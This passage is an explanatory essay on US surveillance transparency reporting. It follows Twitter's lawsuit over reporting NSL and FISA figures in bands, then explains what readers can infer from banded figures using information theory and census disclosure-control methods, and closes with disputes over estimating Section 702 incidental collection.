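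The reporting rules remain in force after the lapse because sections 1873 and 1874 are in Title VI of FISA, while Section 702 is in Title VII, the part with an expiry date. Companies can still use the same four formats, and ODNI must still publish its next national figures in April 2027.

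## Twitter's lawsuit for narrower bands and the right to say zero

The Justice Department held Twitter to the limits in the 2014 letter, although Twitter was not one of the five companies that received it. In its October 2014 *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment*, Twitter objected that the government was imposing the terms of a settlement on companies that had taken no part in it.

Before suing, Twitter had asked for permission. On April 1, 2014, it sent the FBI a two-page draft transparency report about the second half of 2013 and asked which parts, if any, were classified. According to the Ninth Circuit, Twitter wanted to publish six things:

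- the exact numbers of NSLs and FISA orders it had received, including "zero" where that was true, even for one particular kind of FISA order
- the number of NSLs and the number of FISA orders, separately, in bands of 100 starting with 1–99
- the combined number of NSLs and FISA orders in bands of 25 starting with 1–24
- a comparison between these bands and the wider ones in the 2014 letter
- a comparison between Twitter's numbers and those of the five companies that received the letter
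- a description in words of how much national security surveillance Twitter was exposed to

The bands would have added nothing to the exact numbers, so they make most sense as fallbacks in case the FBI refused to allow exact numbers.

### Why it matters where the lowest band starts

The table shows what Twitter would have published if it had received 12 NSLs and no FISA orders in the half-year, and if it had received nothing.

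| Format | 12 NSLs, no FISA orders | Nothing received |
|---|---|---|
| Exact numbers | 12 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Twitter's separate bands of 100 | 1–99 and zero | Zero and zero |
| Twitter's combined bands of 25 | 1–24 | Zero |
| The 2014 letter's combined bands of 250 | 0–249 | 0–249 |

The two reports are identical only in the last row. A band that starts at 0 doesn't reveal whether the company received any demands, while a band that starts at 1 shows that it received at least one. If bands start at 1, a company with no demands has to report zero or leave the space blank, and either one reveals that it received none.

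Reporting zero is a different kind of disclosure from reporting a narrower band. A band of 0–1 would hide whether the FBI had ever contacted the company, while the much wider band of 1–999 would reveal that it had. Twitter was therefore asking for two separate things, more precise figures and permission to say whether the FBI had ever contacted it, and an argument against one isn't automatically an argument against the other.

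Adobe, Cisco, Automattic, Wickr and Nest had already published reports, each saying the company had received no national security demands in at least one period. Twitter later showed these reports to the trial judge. In the Northern District of California's *Twitter, Inc. v. William P. Barr, et al* (2020), the judge accepted that the companies had published these statements, without deciding whether they were true. She didn't discuss why they could report zero when Twitter couldn't. One likely reason is that the secrecy rules bind only companies that have received a demand, so a company that has never received one is free to say so.

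If that is right, the bands protect less than they seem to. An adversary who wants a service without surveillance could look for companies that report zero. He might also suspect that a company reporting 0–249 has received a request at some point, since otherwise it could have reported zero, though he couldn't be sure and wouldn't know when.

### What the FBI refused and what it allowed

The FBI took more than five months to reply. In a letter dated September 9, 2014, it told Twitter that the draft contained classified information and went beyond what the government had let other companies report. It objected to specific numbers and to separate figures for particular types of demand.

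It also objected to fractions and percentages, which makes sense if the number of users is public. On a service with 250 million users, "0.0001 percent of accounts" means 250 accounts.

Twitter could not publish the exact total, but it could put the numbers "in context" with words. For example, it could tell users that the surveillance had affected only an "infinitesimally small percentage" of them.

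This was a poor substitute for a band. On a service with 250 million users, the phrase could describe 25 accounts or 25,000, and a sceptical user could not hold Twitter to it. Read literally, it also implies that the government targeted somebody, whereas a band starting at 0 is supposed to hide whether it did.

Twitter sued in October 2014, arguing that the limits kept it from reassuring its users and made it mislead them with overly broad ranges. When Congress replaced the letter's bands with its own in 2015, Twitter amended its complaint because the new bands still began at zero and were still wider than it wanted.

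### The 2017 ruling against the government

In November 2016, the government asked the court to decide the case in its favour without a trial, relying on public and classified declarations from Michael Steinbach, then head of the FBI's National Security Branch. The trial judge refused on July 6, 2017. Gonzalez Rogers (2017), in *Twitter, Inc. v. Holder et al*, applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American constitutional law. Under this test, the government must prove that a restriction on speech serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, meaning that no less restrictive measure would work as well.

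Nobody disputed that national security was a compelling interest, but the judge objected that Steinbach had not connected that interest to Twitter. He hadn't considered what kind of service Twitter was, how many demands it might have received, or that it had hundreds of millions of users. He had mostly offered what she called a "seemingly boilerplate" description of the mosaic theory. She wanted to know what an adversary could infer from Twitter's own figures, especially several years later.

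She also pointed out that officials had classified the 2013 national totals of NSLs and FISA orders as Top Secret but declassified them in June 2014, and that the government did not claim exceptionally grave damage had followed. This is good evidence that the government sometimes overstates the danger of disclosing a number, but weaker evidence that it does so for a single company's figures.

The government argued that Congress's adoption of the bands was another reason to defer to the FBI. Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Congress had decided more precise reporting would always be dangerous. She also objected that the law treats large and small companies alike, which makes it hard to call narrowly tailored.

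Her ruling did not let Twitter publish. She had found the government's evidence too general, but she allowed the government to submit more. She also ordered it to move forward on security clearances for two of Twitter's lawyers so that they could examine the secret evidence.

### Three secret declarations and a reversal

The government at first declined to submit anything further. In September 2018, the FBI finished its background check on Lee Rubin, Twitter's lead lawyer, and approved him, but still refused to show him Steinbach's classified declaration. Carl Ghattas, who then held Steinbach's old job, said that a clearance was not enough. He said a person also had to need the information for a government function, and that helping a company sue the government did not qualify.

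Twitter asked the judge to order access, and she told the government to explain why she shouldn't. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Holder et al* (2019), a motion filed on March 15, the Department of Justice asked her to deny access or else dismiss the case under the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of court when disclosing it would harm national security. To support the claim, the government gave her another classified declaration, from Michael McGarrity of the FBI.

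McGarrity wrote his declaration to defend the privilege, but it changed the judge's mind about the bands. In June 2019, she said that it explained the danger of Twitter's report in "far greater detail" than before and that she was inclined to reverse herself. Both sides then asked her not to reconsider the case based on that document. The government proposed to start again with new declarations from the FBI's Jay Tabb. Twitter (2019) filed its own motion for judgment in October and asked that, if the motion failed, its cleared lawyer be allowed to read Tabb's classified declaration.

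On April 17, 2020, Gonzalez Rogers ruled for the government. She still applied strict scrutiny but now found that the restrictions passed it and that "no more narrow tailoring" was possible. She relied on all three classified declarations, including McGarrity's, and denied Rubin access to Tabb's.

The EFF complained that the judge had spent only one paragraph on Twitter's First Amendment right to inform the public. In that paragraph she states her conclusion but none of the facts behind it. She may have had excellent reasons to change her mind, since the new evidence was evidently much more specific, but a reader who found her 2017 objections convincing cannot tell how they were answered.

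### The Tabb declaration against Twitter's bands

Tabb also wrote a public declaration, which explains more fully than any other open source why the government wanted wide bands starting at zero. Some of his warnings, which cover trends, types of collection, the arrival of a first order and imitation by other companies, apply to Twitter's proposals much more strongly than others. He thought the Islamic State was among the adversaries that could use the figures, according to The Washington Times (2020).

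His point about changes over time is strong against exact numbers, which would show every rise and fall, but much weaker against bands. If Twitter's combined total rose from 30 to 45, its report would stay at 25–49. If it rose from 49 to 50, readers would see the change but not whether NSLs or FISA orders had caused it. Bands of 100 would hide more. Congress allows bands of that width for combined yearly totals, so the government would have to show that they become too narrow when a company reports every six months or separates NSLs from FISA orders.

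The point about types of collection applies poorly to Twitter's bands, which would have separated NSLs from FISA orders but not, as the court describes them, content from other records. A report of 1–99 FISA orders would not have shown whether the government had read anyone's messages. The 500 format in section 1874 separates content from non-content, so Congress accepts that division as long as the lowest band starts at zero. The point applies better to Twitter's exact numbers, because reporting zero for one kind of FISA order would have ruled out one kind of surveillance for that period.

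Tabb's argument was stronger on the question of whether a service had ever received an order. He explained that starting the lowest band at zero keeps adversaries from being certain that the government is collecting from a service or has recently begun to. A small service that went from reporting zero to reporting 1–24 would reveal this, and widening the band would not prevent it as long as the band started at 1.

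For Twitter, though, reporting "at least one" would have revealed little, because a spy could not safely assume that the government had never sent a demand to a service with hundreds of millions of users. The Ninth Circuit even wrote that Twitter was under secrecy duties "based on its receipt of NSLs and FISA orders". This may be loose drafting, since elsewhere the judges wrote as if the numbers might be zero, and it doesn't refer to any particular half-year. But it comes close to publicly disclosing the same information as a band of 1–99.

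A zero from Twitter would have been more revealing because it would have been surprising. If a platform of that size had received no FISA orders for six months, an adversary could reasonably infer that the government was not using FISA to get new information there. Relying on that inference would be risky, because older orders might still be in force and the government might have other ways to get information. But disclosing zero clearly still carries some danger when a company is large, and Gonzalez Rogers's 2017 point about Twitter's size doesn't address that danger.

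Tabb's prediction that other companies would want the same freedom is very plausible, since five of them had already gone to court for exact figures. It is also the best reason for a rule that seems excessive for Twitter alone. If every service could use Twitter's bands, small ones would reveal whether they had any surveillance, and adversaries would know which services to switch to.

Twitter replied that the government had to justify the restriction on Twitter and couldn't do so by pointing to what others might publish. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, reasoning that the FBI could consider what an adversary would learn by reading Twitter's report alongside others. That reasoning is fair, but a court that allowed Twitter to use bands of 25 because of its size would not have to allow the same for a service with 10,000 users. Tabb's prediction supports a rule that varies with size at least as well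 as it supports a single rule for everyone.

### How the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny

Twitter appealed, and three judges heard the case in August 2021. On March 6, 2023, they unanimously ruled for the government.

Neither side had wanted ordinary strict scrutiny. The government asked for a less demanding test, arguing that Twitter knew the figures only because it had taken part in secret investigations. Twitter wanted an "extraordinarily exacting" test, based on the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a classified history of the Vietnam War. The EFF and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argued in a joint brief supporting Twitter that the government must show that banning publication in advance is the only way to protect its interest.

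The Ninth Circuit chose the ordinary test because it had already applied that test to the rule that forbids a company from revealing a single NSL. The court considered a ban on disclosing the number of NSLs to be effectively the same restriction, "just aggregated".

That step needed more argument than it got. In 2017, Gonzalez Rogers thought that a secret about one investigation was very different from a total that identifies no investigation. Even when she ruled for the government in 2020, she wrote that she had never been persuaded that a duty to hide each order implied a duty to hide the number of orders. Section 1874 lets companies that must hide individual orders publish totals in bands. The appeals court's comparison is convincing for a total of one or two, which nearly identifies the order, but not for a total in the hundreds.

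The judges also applied strict scrutiny less strictly than its name suggests. They deferred to the government's factual judgments about national security, though not to its reading of the First Amendment, and did not require the restriction to be "perfectly tailored". The EFF called this a much more deferential test than the Constitution requires.

The main opinion relied mostly on the classified declarations. Judge Daniel Bress wrote that they gave detailed examples of the threats and that the public declarations became convincing in light of those examples. The judges also concluded from the classified declarations that the FBI had considered Twitter's particular situation, which Twitter had disputed.

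Twitter argued that it could not answer evidence its lawyers had never seen, and that due process entitled Rubin to read it. Unlike some parties who had sought secret evidence in earlier cases, Twitter was neither a foreign national nor a designated terrorist organisation. The court accepted that Twitter "cannot respond to what it does not know" but found no constitutional right to the documents. Twitter had public versions of the declarations, two courts had examined the secret ones, and the government could sometimes withhold evidence even from a lawyer with a clearance.

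Nobody in the courtroom had both the secret evidence and a reason to attack it. Judges can read a declaration critically without help, but they can't easily supply what a company's own engineers and lawyers know. Rubin might have been able to show that Twitter's users couldn't draw some inference the FBI feared, or that another company had already published the same fact.

### Judge VanDyke's separate opinion

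Lawrence VanDyke agreed with the outcome but thought the court didn't need the secret evidence. In his view, Tabb's public declaration was enough once judges gave it the "significant weight" that the Supreme Court requires on national security. The government had to show a logical connection between the figures and the harm, but didn't have to supply every specific fact.

One clear advantage of VanDyke's approach is that outsiders can check it by comparing Tabb's reasons with Twitter's bands. But the comparison favors the government less than VanDyke thought, because Tabb's reasons are strong objections to exact numbers and zeros but only weak objections to a combined band of 25–49. VanDyke found the restriction well tailored partly because it covered exactly the information that Congress and the FBI considered harmful. That shows that the ban matches the government's opinion about the danger,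 but Twitter was disputing whether that opinion was right.

Twitter blamed the ban on the FBI's decision to classify its report, but VanDyke traced it to the surveillance statutes, which order companies to keep each investigation secret. He reasoned that any total reveals that at least some of these investigations exist, and that section 1874 is the only exception to the ban. Gonzalez Rogers had rejected that reasoning. In VanDyke's view, a company may publish only the totals that Congress listed or the government agrees to.

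### The dispute over who must go to court

Twitter's second argument concerned procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors. It held that a censorship system needs three safeguards. The censor may block speech only briefly before a judge considers it, the judge must act quickly, and the censor must be the one to go to court and prove its case.

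Twitter had received none of the *Freedman* safeguards in the usual form. It waited more than five months for an answer, had to file the lawsuit itself and then spent years in court. In 2017, Gonzalez Rogers had suggested that the system failed the *Freedman* test. Section 1874, for instance, lets the government agree to more detailed reports but gives companies no procedure for requesting them and no review if the government refuses. In 2020 she decided that Twitter had not properly raised the issue, though she wrote in a footnote that the FBI's review "closely resembles" the censorship in *Freedman*.

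On appeal, the government conceded that Twitter had raised the *Freedman* argument. The Ninth Circuit held that *Freedman* did not apply, because Twitter had learned the information from the government through a confidential process. It compared the company to a newspaper that obtains documents from its opponent in a lawsuit and to a grand jury witness who hears someone else's testimony. Courts can order both to keep such information secret without following *Freedman*. A film-maker, by contrast, already has the material before the censor is involved.

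The comparison works well for the contents of an NSL, which the FBI wrote, but less well for a count that Twitter made from its own files, and least well for zero. A company that has received no FISA orders has learned nothing about them from the government through a confidential process. The Ninth Circuit did not address that difficulty separately, although Twitter had expressly asked to report zero.

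In its brief to the Supreme Court, EFF (2023) argued that the Ninth Circuit was wrong to exclude information "generated by the government" from the usual protections. EFF also warned that the reasoning could reach far beyond technology companies and let officials silence a witness whom the police had interviewed, or someone whom an officer had mistreated. The prediction seems exaggerated, because the court was discussing classified information and legal duties of secrecy, which most witnesses don't have. But the worry is understandable, because the court referred broadly to information sent confidentially "as part of a legitimate government process".

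The court added that Twitter had received plenty of process anyway. The FBI had met with the company, the government had borne the burden of proof, and Twitter had sued within about four weeks of the refusal without apparent difficulty. The judges attributed the delay to the rounds of classified declarations, which they considered indispensable, but those rounds were needed largely because the government's first attempt had failed. By the time of the ruling, the figures were more than nine years old, and Twitter still couldn't publish them. A small company with the same complaint would probably have given up, and *Freedman* was meant to prevent that.

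### The petition to the Supreme Court

Twitter, by then X Corp., asked a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, with a supporting brief from the EFF, and then petitioned the Supreme Court. According to SCOTUSblog's *X Corp. v. Garland*, the company asked the Court to decide whether the government must provide the *Freedman* safeguards when it forbids companies to disclose national security demands, and whether courts should apply the "extraordinarily exacting" test instead of ordinary strict scrutiny.

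X had some reason to hope the Supreme Court would hear its case, because the Court often takes cases to settle disagreements between appeals courts. In 2008, the federal appeals court in New York had held that *Freedman* applied to the secrecy rules for individual NSLs, and the Ninth Circuit had openly disagreed with it. The government's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*, by Prelogar, Boynton and colleagues, urged the Court not to take X's case.

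On January 8, 2024, the Supreme Court refused to hear the case. It gave no reason, MediaPost reported. The refusal ended the lawsuit almost ten years after Twitter sent its draft to the FBI, but it doesn't mean that the justices agreed with the Ninth Circuit.

The ban on publishing the 2013 figures may outlast their classification. Information normally stays classified for ten years, although officials can extend this to 25. VanDyke cited the ten-year limit when he rejected Twitter's complaint that the restriction had no end date. But if he was right that the ban comes from the surveillance statutes, the company might still be unable to publish the figures after their classification expires.

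## What readers can work out from a series of bands

In 2017, the judge in Twitter's case wanted to know what an adversary could infer from the company's figures. That depends partly on what the adversary already knows, but anyone can work out much of it from the published bands with arithmetic.

### How much one band tells a reader

Information theory measures how much a reader learns, in units called bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities gives one bit. Suppose a company's count is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 9,999. Bands of 1,000 sort those numbers into ten groups, so a published band gives readers log2(10), or about 3.3 bits. Bands of 100 sort them into a hundred groups and give 6.6 bits, while the exact count would give 13.3 bits.

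On these assumptions, halving the band width always adds one bit of information. The bands of 500 that Congress created in 2015 therefore give readers one more bit per figure than the bands of 1,000 in the 2014 letter. Readers would need another nine bits to get from a band of 500 to the exact number.

Real counts aren't equally likely, and most readers know it. If readers thought a band had probability p, they learn log2(1/p) bits when a company reports it. Suppose they were already 95 percent sure that a company would report 0–999, and spread the other 5 percent evenly over the nine higher bands. A report of 0–999 then gives them 0.07 bits. A report of 4,000–4,999 would give them 7.5 bits, but they will rarely see one. On average they learn about 0.4 bits from the report, compared with 3.3 when every count was equally likely. This is why readers learned almost nothing from the identical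 lines of 0–999 in the first reports of 2014.

Readers also can't learn from a band which numbers inside it are more likely. A reader who thinks a small email service probably gets fewer than five orders has no reason to raise her guess to 250 because the service reports 0–499.

Bits don't measure importance, either. The difference between 0 and 1 may matter far more to a spy than the difference between 4,000 and 5,000, but bands of 1,000 starting at 0–999 hide the first difference and reveal the second.

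### Error relative to the count

Customers usually care about proportions, so it makes sense to compare the width of a band with the size of the number inside it.

| True count | Band of 1,000 | Order-of-magnitude band |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0–999 | 10–99 |
| 400 | 0–999 | 100–999 |
| 4,000 | 4,000–4,999 | 1,000–9,999 |
| 12,500 | 12,000–12,999 | 10,000–99,999 |

When the true count is 40, readers learn almost nothing from a band 1,000 wide, because they can't rule out zero or a number 25 times as large. When the true count is 12,500, the top of the band is only about 8 percent above the bottom, and a reader who guesses the middle will be wrong by at most about 4 percent.

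For an order-of-magnitude band such as 10–99, the guess that minimizes the worst-case error factor is about 31, which is off by a factor of just over three at most. These bands are more precise than bands of 1,000 when the count is below 1,000 and less precise above it. They suit quantities that grow many times over, such as AI training compute, better than the yearly ups and downs of a telephone company's orders.

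A fixed band width hides little once the numbers are large, as Apple's reports show. Until 2018, Apple published combined totals in bands of 250. The 2016 figures are in MacRumors' *Apple's Latest Transparency Report Shows Spike in U.S. Government Data Requests* (2017), and the 2017 figures are in MacRumors' *Apple's Latest Transparency Report Shows Jump in National Security Requests* (2017) and MacRumors (2018).

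| Half-year | National security requests | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2016 | 2,750–2,999 | 2,000–2,249 |
| July–December 2016 | 5,750–5,999 | 4,750–4,999 |
| January–June 2017 | 13,250–13,499 | 9,000–9,249 |
| July–December 2017 | 16,000–16,249 | 8,000–8,249 |

Readers can work out the minimum growth from one half-year to the next by dividing the bottom of the later band by the top of the earlier one, and the maximum by dividing the top of the later band by the bottom of the earlier one. Requests grew by a factor of 1.9 to 2.2, then by 2.2 to 2.3, and then by only about 1.2. Growth slowed sharply in late 2017, wherever the true counts fell within the bands.

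In the last half-year, requests rose by at least 2,501 while accounts fell by at least 751. Requests per account rose from at most 1.5 to at least 1.9. Readers can see this change despite the bands of 250, but its meaning is unclear. Apple counts accounts for which it provided data, so the fall could reflect more successful objections instead of fewer targets.

### Two reports on the same period

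A second report can narrow the range given in the first. Suppose a company reports 0–249 demands for the first half of the year, 250–499 for the second half and 600–699 for the whole year. The second half had at most 499, so the first must have had at least 600 − 499 = 101. By the same reasoning, the second half had at least 600 − 249 = 351. The ranges shrink to 101–249 for the first half and 351–499 for the second.

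The two half-year bands alone allow 62,500 pairs of numbers. The annual band reduces that to 9,950, so readers can rule out about five in every six pairs.

How much the ranges narrow depends on which band the annual figure falls in. An annual band of 400–499 would not have narrowed either half-year range. A band of 700–799 would have narrowed them to 201–249 and 451–499, because the two half-year figures can add up to 700 only if both are near the top of their bands.

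Section 1874 probably doesn't let a company publish both kinds of report. The U.S. Code allows a company to report its demands "using one of the following structures", which most naturally means that a demand counted in one format can't appear again in another. A company could argue that "one" applies to each report separately, so it may publish two reports with different structures. That reading seems weaker, because companies would no longer have to choose between narrow bands and separate categories.

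Suppose a company used both the 500 and the 250 format for the same half-year. It reports 500–999 FISA orders for content, 0–499 for non-content and 0–499 NSLs, and then a combined total of 500–749. Readers could work out that it had at most 749 content orders, and at most 249 non-content orders and NSLs combined.

Apple created no such overlap when it changed formats, because it made the switch between one half-year and the next.

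Even a company with permission to publish both would have to account for the days each one covers. The statute's half-yearly reports cover 180 days each, so two of them leave out five days of an ordinary year. If ten demands arrived in those five days, the first half-year in the example might have had only 91.

The statute also can't prevent readers from narrowing a band with figures published outside it. In November 2013, Apple's *Report on Government Information Requests* (2013) gave a combined range of 1,000–2,000 law enforcement and national security requests about accounts for the first half of that year. Two months later, Apple's *Update on National Security and Law Enforcement Orders* (2014) separately reported 927 law enforcement requests and 0–249 national security orders for the same period. If the combined total was at least 1,000, then at least 73 of the requests were national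 security orders. The band narrows to 73–249, and readers can tell that Apple received some.

This subtraction works only if Apple counted the same requests in both reports. Apple wrote that the January figures replaced the November ones, and it may have corrected something in between. Readers can't check the result against the account figures, because the 2,330 accounts in law enforcement requests already fall within the earlier range of 2,000–3,000.

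The FBI had seen this danger in June 2013, when it refused to let companies publish a combined range alongside an exact criminal count. In its 2014 letter, the government allowed exact criminal counts, apparently without considering the combined ranges that were already public. A government that later narrows its bands has to consider every older figure that readers have kept.

### Crossing a boundary

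The reported band changes only when the count crosses a boundary. If readers have no idea where in a band of 250 the count lies, a rise of 6 has a 2.4 percent chance of crossing into the next band, a rise of 200 has an 80 percent chance, and a rise of 250 is certain to cross.

When a company moves from reporting 0–249 to reporting 250–499, readers learn that its count rose by between 1 and 499. This shows the direction of the change but is a poor measure of its size. If the company goes straight from 0–249 to 500–749, its count rose by at least 251.

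Readers can learn much more from a change of band when they know that the count changes slowly. Suppose a company's count never moves by more than 20 from one half-year to the next. If its report changes from 0–249 to 250–499, the earlier count must have been 230–249 and the later one 250–269, which leaves 20 possible numbers for each instead of 250.

A small service has better protection, because even a rise from 0 to 200 stays within the lowest band.

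### Adding companies together

Uncertainty grows when readers add reports together. If five companies each report 0–999, their combined total is between 0 and 4,995, and readers can safely rely only on that full range. If the five counts were independent and every number in the band equally likely, the total would fall between roughly 1,200 and 3,800 about 95 percent of the time, because high counts at some companies would tend to offset low counts at others. But surveillance counts probably aren't spread that evenly, and all five could be under 50.

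An exact total can narrow the range for each company. If readers knew that the five companies had received 4,900 orders in total, they could work out that each had received at least 904, since the other four could have received at most 999 each, or 3,996 together. If the total were 100, no company could have received more than 100.

ODNI's exact national counts don't make this attack possible, because they use different units from the companies' figures.

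### How statisticians break and protect ranges

Statistical agencies had this problem long before technology companies did. They publish tables about people and firms while promising to keep each answer confidential. Their methods for doing this are called statistical disclosure control. In one method, cell suppression, the agency leaves a sensitive number out of a table or replaces it with a range.

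The US Census Bureau used ranges in its *County Business Patterns*, which gives employment by industry in every county. For 2010, it reported 33 workers in agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting in Autauga County, Alabama, including 27 in forestry and logging. The only other industry in that group in the county was support services for farming and forestry, for which the Bureau gave a code meaning 0–19. *Imputing Missing Values in the US Census Bureau's County Business Patterns* (Eckert, Fort and colleagues, 2020) points out that the hidden number must be 33 − 27 = 6. The Bureau had also randomly altered the two published figures by up to 2 percent, so the true number could be 5, 6 or 7, which still leaves readers with three possible values instead of twenty.

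Isserman and Westervelt (2006), in *1.5 Million Missing Numbers*, applied this reasoning to the whole country. The Bureau had replaced 1.5 million employment figures, about two in every three, with ranges in its 2002 data. They first narrowed each range as far as possible, using the fact that industries must add up to larger industries and counties to states. They then estimated the hidden numbers and adjusted the estimates until the totals matched. The Upjohn Institute, an employment research organisation, uses a version of their method to provide estimates for each year since 1998.

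Many of these are only estimates. Eckert and colleagues choose numbers as close as possible to the middle of each range while making the totals add up, and they warn that the results may not match the true figures. The Autauga figure is more worrying for the Bureau because readers can work it out without guessing where in the range the number lies.

The usual defence is to hide a second number, so that readers can't work out the first by subtraction. sdcTools' *Frequency tables*, a handbook chapter on protecting official statistics, calls this secondary suppression. In Autauga, the Bureau could have hidden the 27 too, but it would have withheld a harmless figure to protect a sensitive one, and it would have had to hide the same figures in every related table.

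The chapter also describes differencing attacks, in which someone subtracts one table from another that nearly matches it. In its example, one table shows 6 men who work under 20 hours a week and another shows 7 who work under 25, so exactly one man works 20 to 24 hours, although neither table reports that group separately.

Surveillance bands could have the same weakness if their boundaries didn't line up. For example, if a company used bands of 100 and 250 for the same total and placed it in both 200–299 and 250–499, readers would know that it was 250–299. Bands of 250, 500 and 1,000 do line up, so a wider band adds no information once readers have a narrower one for the same number.

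Rounding is no safer if the agency always rounds to the nearest multiple. sdcTools gives the example of an area with 3 men and 3 women, with all figures rounded to the nearest 5. The table shows 5 men, 5 women and 5 people in total. Each 5 could be any number from 3 to 7. But if there are at least 3 men and at least 3 women, and no more than 7 people in total, there must be 3 or 4 of each, so the table reveals most of what the rounding was supposed to hide.

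Random rounding makes the original figures harder to work out. When rounding to multiples of 3, an agency turns a count of 1 into 0 two-thirds of the time and into 3 the rest of the time, so readers who see a 0 can't tell whether the original count was zero. In controlled rounding, the agency chooses rounded numbers that add up to the rounded totals. This leaves no discrepancies for readers to exploit, but it is difficult across many linked tables.

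With enough tables, an attacker can work out more than the values of single cells. *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018) defines a reconstruction attack as an attempt to copy a confidential database, record by record, using only the statistics published from it. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023) tried this with 34 census tables on sex, age, race and ethnicity, and found the published summaries "highly susceptible to reconstruction". A company that publishes six bands every six months is much less vulnerable, because six ranges can't identify hundreds of separate orders.

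Agencies turned to differential privacy partly because they worried about reconstruction. The method limits how much any single record can affect what they publish. The agency adds enough random noise to each count that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, where the agency sets ε (epsilon). If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, and the standard method moves a count up or down by about ten on average. A company with one order would then be about as likely to publish any given result as a company with none.

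Bands offer no such guarantee. One more order will change the published band for a company with 249 orders, but not for a company with 100.

Even so, differential privacy would be an awkward replacement for bands. Its protection weakens as the number of orders grows, and fifty extra orders could change the probability of a result by a factor of nearly 150. It also weakens when the same order stays in force across several reports. And customers would lose the firm limits that a band gives them. A company that reports 0–99 received no more than 99 demands, whereas a noisy figure of 12 could occasionally come from a true count of 40.

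### Which inferences bands prevent

In a ruling quoted by Fortune (2023), the Ninth Circuit worried that adversaries would learn "what is being surveilled and what is not being surveilled". Bands prevent this quite well for a small service, as long as the lowest band starts at zero and the count stays inside it. The protection fails if readers can subtract another figure, as they apparently could with Apple's figures.

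Bands hide most small changes at a large company, but a few will happen to cross a boundary, and neither the company nor the FBI can choose which. Bands only blur large changes, and for a company as large as Apple they barely do that. Wider bands would hide more, but one wide enough to hide a rise from 3,000 requests to 16,000 would give customers almost no information.

To learn what kind of information the government collects, readers mainly need the company to report content separately. The width of its bands matters less.

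Although Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Tells Twitter It Can't Reveal Exactly How Many National Security* (2023) made fun of the Tabb declaration's prediction that other companies would copy Twitter, it agreed that the government would probably have to let them. But the existing bands already let an adversary compare the largest companies and see that the government seeks data on tens of thousands of Apple and Google accounts. The bands usually don't show which of a hundred small services has no surveillance at all, which would be more useful to an adversary.

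## Government estimates of Americans under surveillance and civilians killed by drones

Companies that report in bands know the exact numbers they are withholding, but the US government has said it doesn't know some of the numbers it has been asked for. These include how many Americans' messages it collects under Section 702 and how many civilians its strikes on suspected terrorists have killed. Officials repeatedly refused to estimate the number of Americans' messages, but in 2016 they published a range for civilian deaths.

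### A request for an order of magnitude

If an agency targets a foreigner under Section 702 and that person emails someone in Chicago, the agency gets the email without a warrant. Officials call this incidental collection.

Early versions of the 2008 law that created Section 702 would have required the government to estimate incidental collection regularly, according to Kulshrestha and Mayer's *Estimating Incidental Collection in Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2022). The Bush administration said this was impossible, and Congress settled for a weaker rule. Agencies that set up a procedure for making estimates would have to share it and the results with Congress and the surveillance court, but an agency could comply by never setting one up.

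In July 2011, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, two Democrats on the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked whether the government could count the people in the United States whose communications it had reviewed under the law. ODNI (2011) replied that this was "not reasonably possible". It referred them to classified reports that gave the number of intelligence reports mentioning an American and the number of targets who later turned out to be in the United States.

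The senators next asked the inspectors general of the intelligence community and the National Security Agency (NSA) whether an estimate was feasible. McCullough (2012), the intelligence community's inspector general, deferred to his NSA counterpart, who had concluded that his office lacked the capacity to do the job and that giving it enough resources would probably impede the NSA's mission. The NSA inspector general and the agency's leaders also thought that such a review would itself violate Americans' privacy.

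Wyden told the Senate he could accept that an exact count might be difficult, but found it hard to believe that even an estimate was impossible. According to *Secret Law* (2012), Wyden's own timeline of the dispute, he and twelve other senators asked in July 2012 whether the agencies could at least estimate the order of magnitude of the number of US communications collected, for example, "is it closer to 100, or 100,000, or 100 million?"

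If a reader thought those three answers equally likely, learning the right one would give her only about 1.6 bits of information. Today she could nearly rule out the smallest without being told, because if only one in a hundred of the nearly 350,000 targets in 2025 exchanged a single message with someone in the United States, that would make about 3,500 communications. She would need inside knowledge to choose between the other two answers.

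ODNI replied in August but answered only two of the senators' four questions, both in a classified attachment. In a November letter quoted in Techdirt's *House Reps To James Clapper* (2016), the senators complained that they still had no direct answer about the order of magnitude. They pointed out that the NSA's director had publicly denied having "millions or hundreds of millions of dossiers on people", which suggested to them that somebody had an idea of the scale. The denial wasn't conclusive evidence of this, because an agency could hold 100 million messages without compiling a dossier on anyone.

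James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told the senators that he could add nothing "in an unclassified format", according to the ACLU's *Nation's Top Spies Still Mum*. He preferred a classified meeting to giving them "imprecise, unclassified information". In 2011, ODNI had given a different reason, that it couldn't work out a number, which would mean there was no number to classify. The two reasons are consistent only if the agencies had a rough idea they considered secret, or if the explanation of why they couldn't count was secret.

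### What the NSA's own sample suggests

The NSA had already done a similar count. In 2011 the surveillance court was worried about messages between people who were all inside the United States, which were turning up in "upstream" collection. This collection takes data from telecommunications networks instead of email companies. To estimate how many such messages there were, NSA staff manually reviewed a random sample of 50,440 of the more than 13.25 million internet transactions collected in six months.

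A sample that large gives a very precise estimate. If one in ten of the sampled transactions had involved somebody in the United States, the estimated total would be about 1.3 million, with a margin of error of roughly 35,000. Even a sample of 500 would have given a range of about 1.0 to 1.7 million, which is precise enough to answer the senators' question.

An email address doesn't show where its owner lives, but an agency can report a range that reflects this uncertainty. If analysts linked 10 percent of the sampled messages to someone in the United States and couldn't determine the location for another 30 percent, they could report that between 10 and 40 percent involved someone in the country, or 1.3 to 5.3 million messages. This range is wide but would still rule out totals as low as 100,000 or as high as 100 million.

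So the 2012 claim about resources was a weak reason to refuse an order-of-magnitude estimate, though it may have justified refusing an exact count. In a letter quoted in emptywheel's *Privacy Community Lets Dan Coats Off Easy in Letter* (2017), privacy groups later wrote that there was "no evidence" the 2011 review had impeded any NSA operations.

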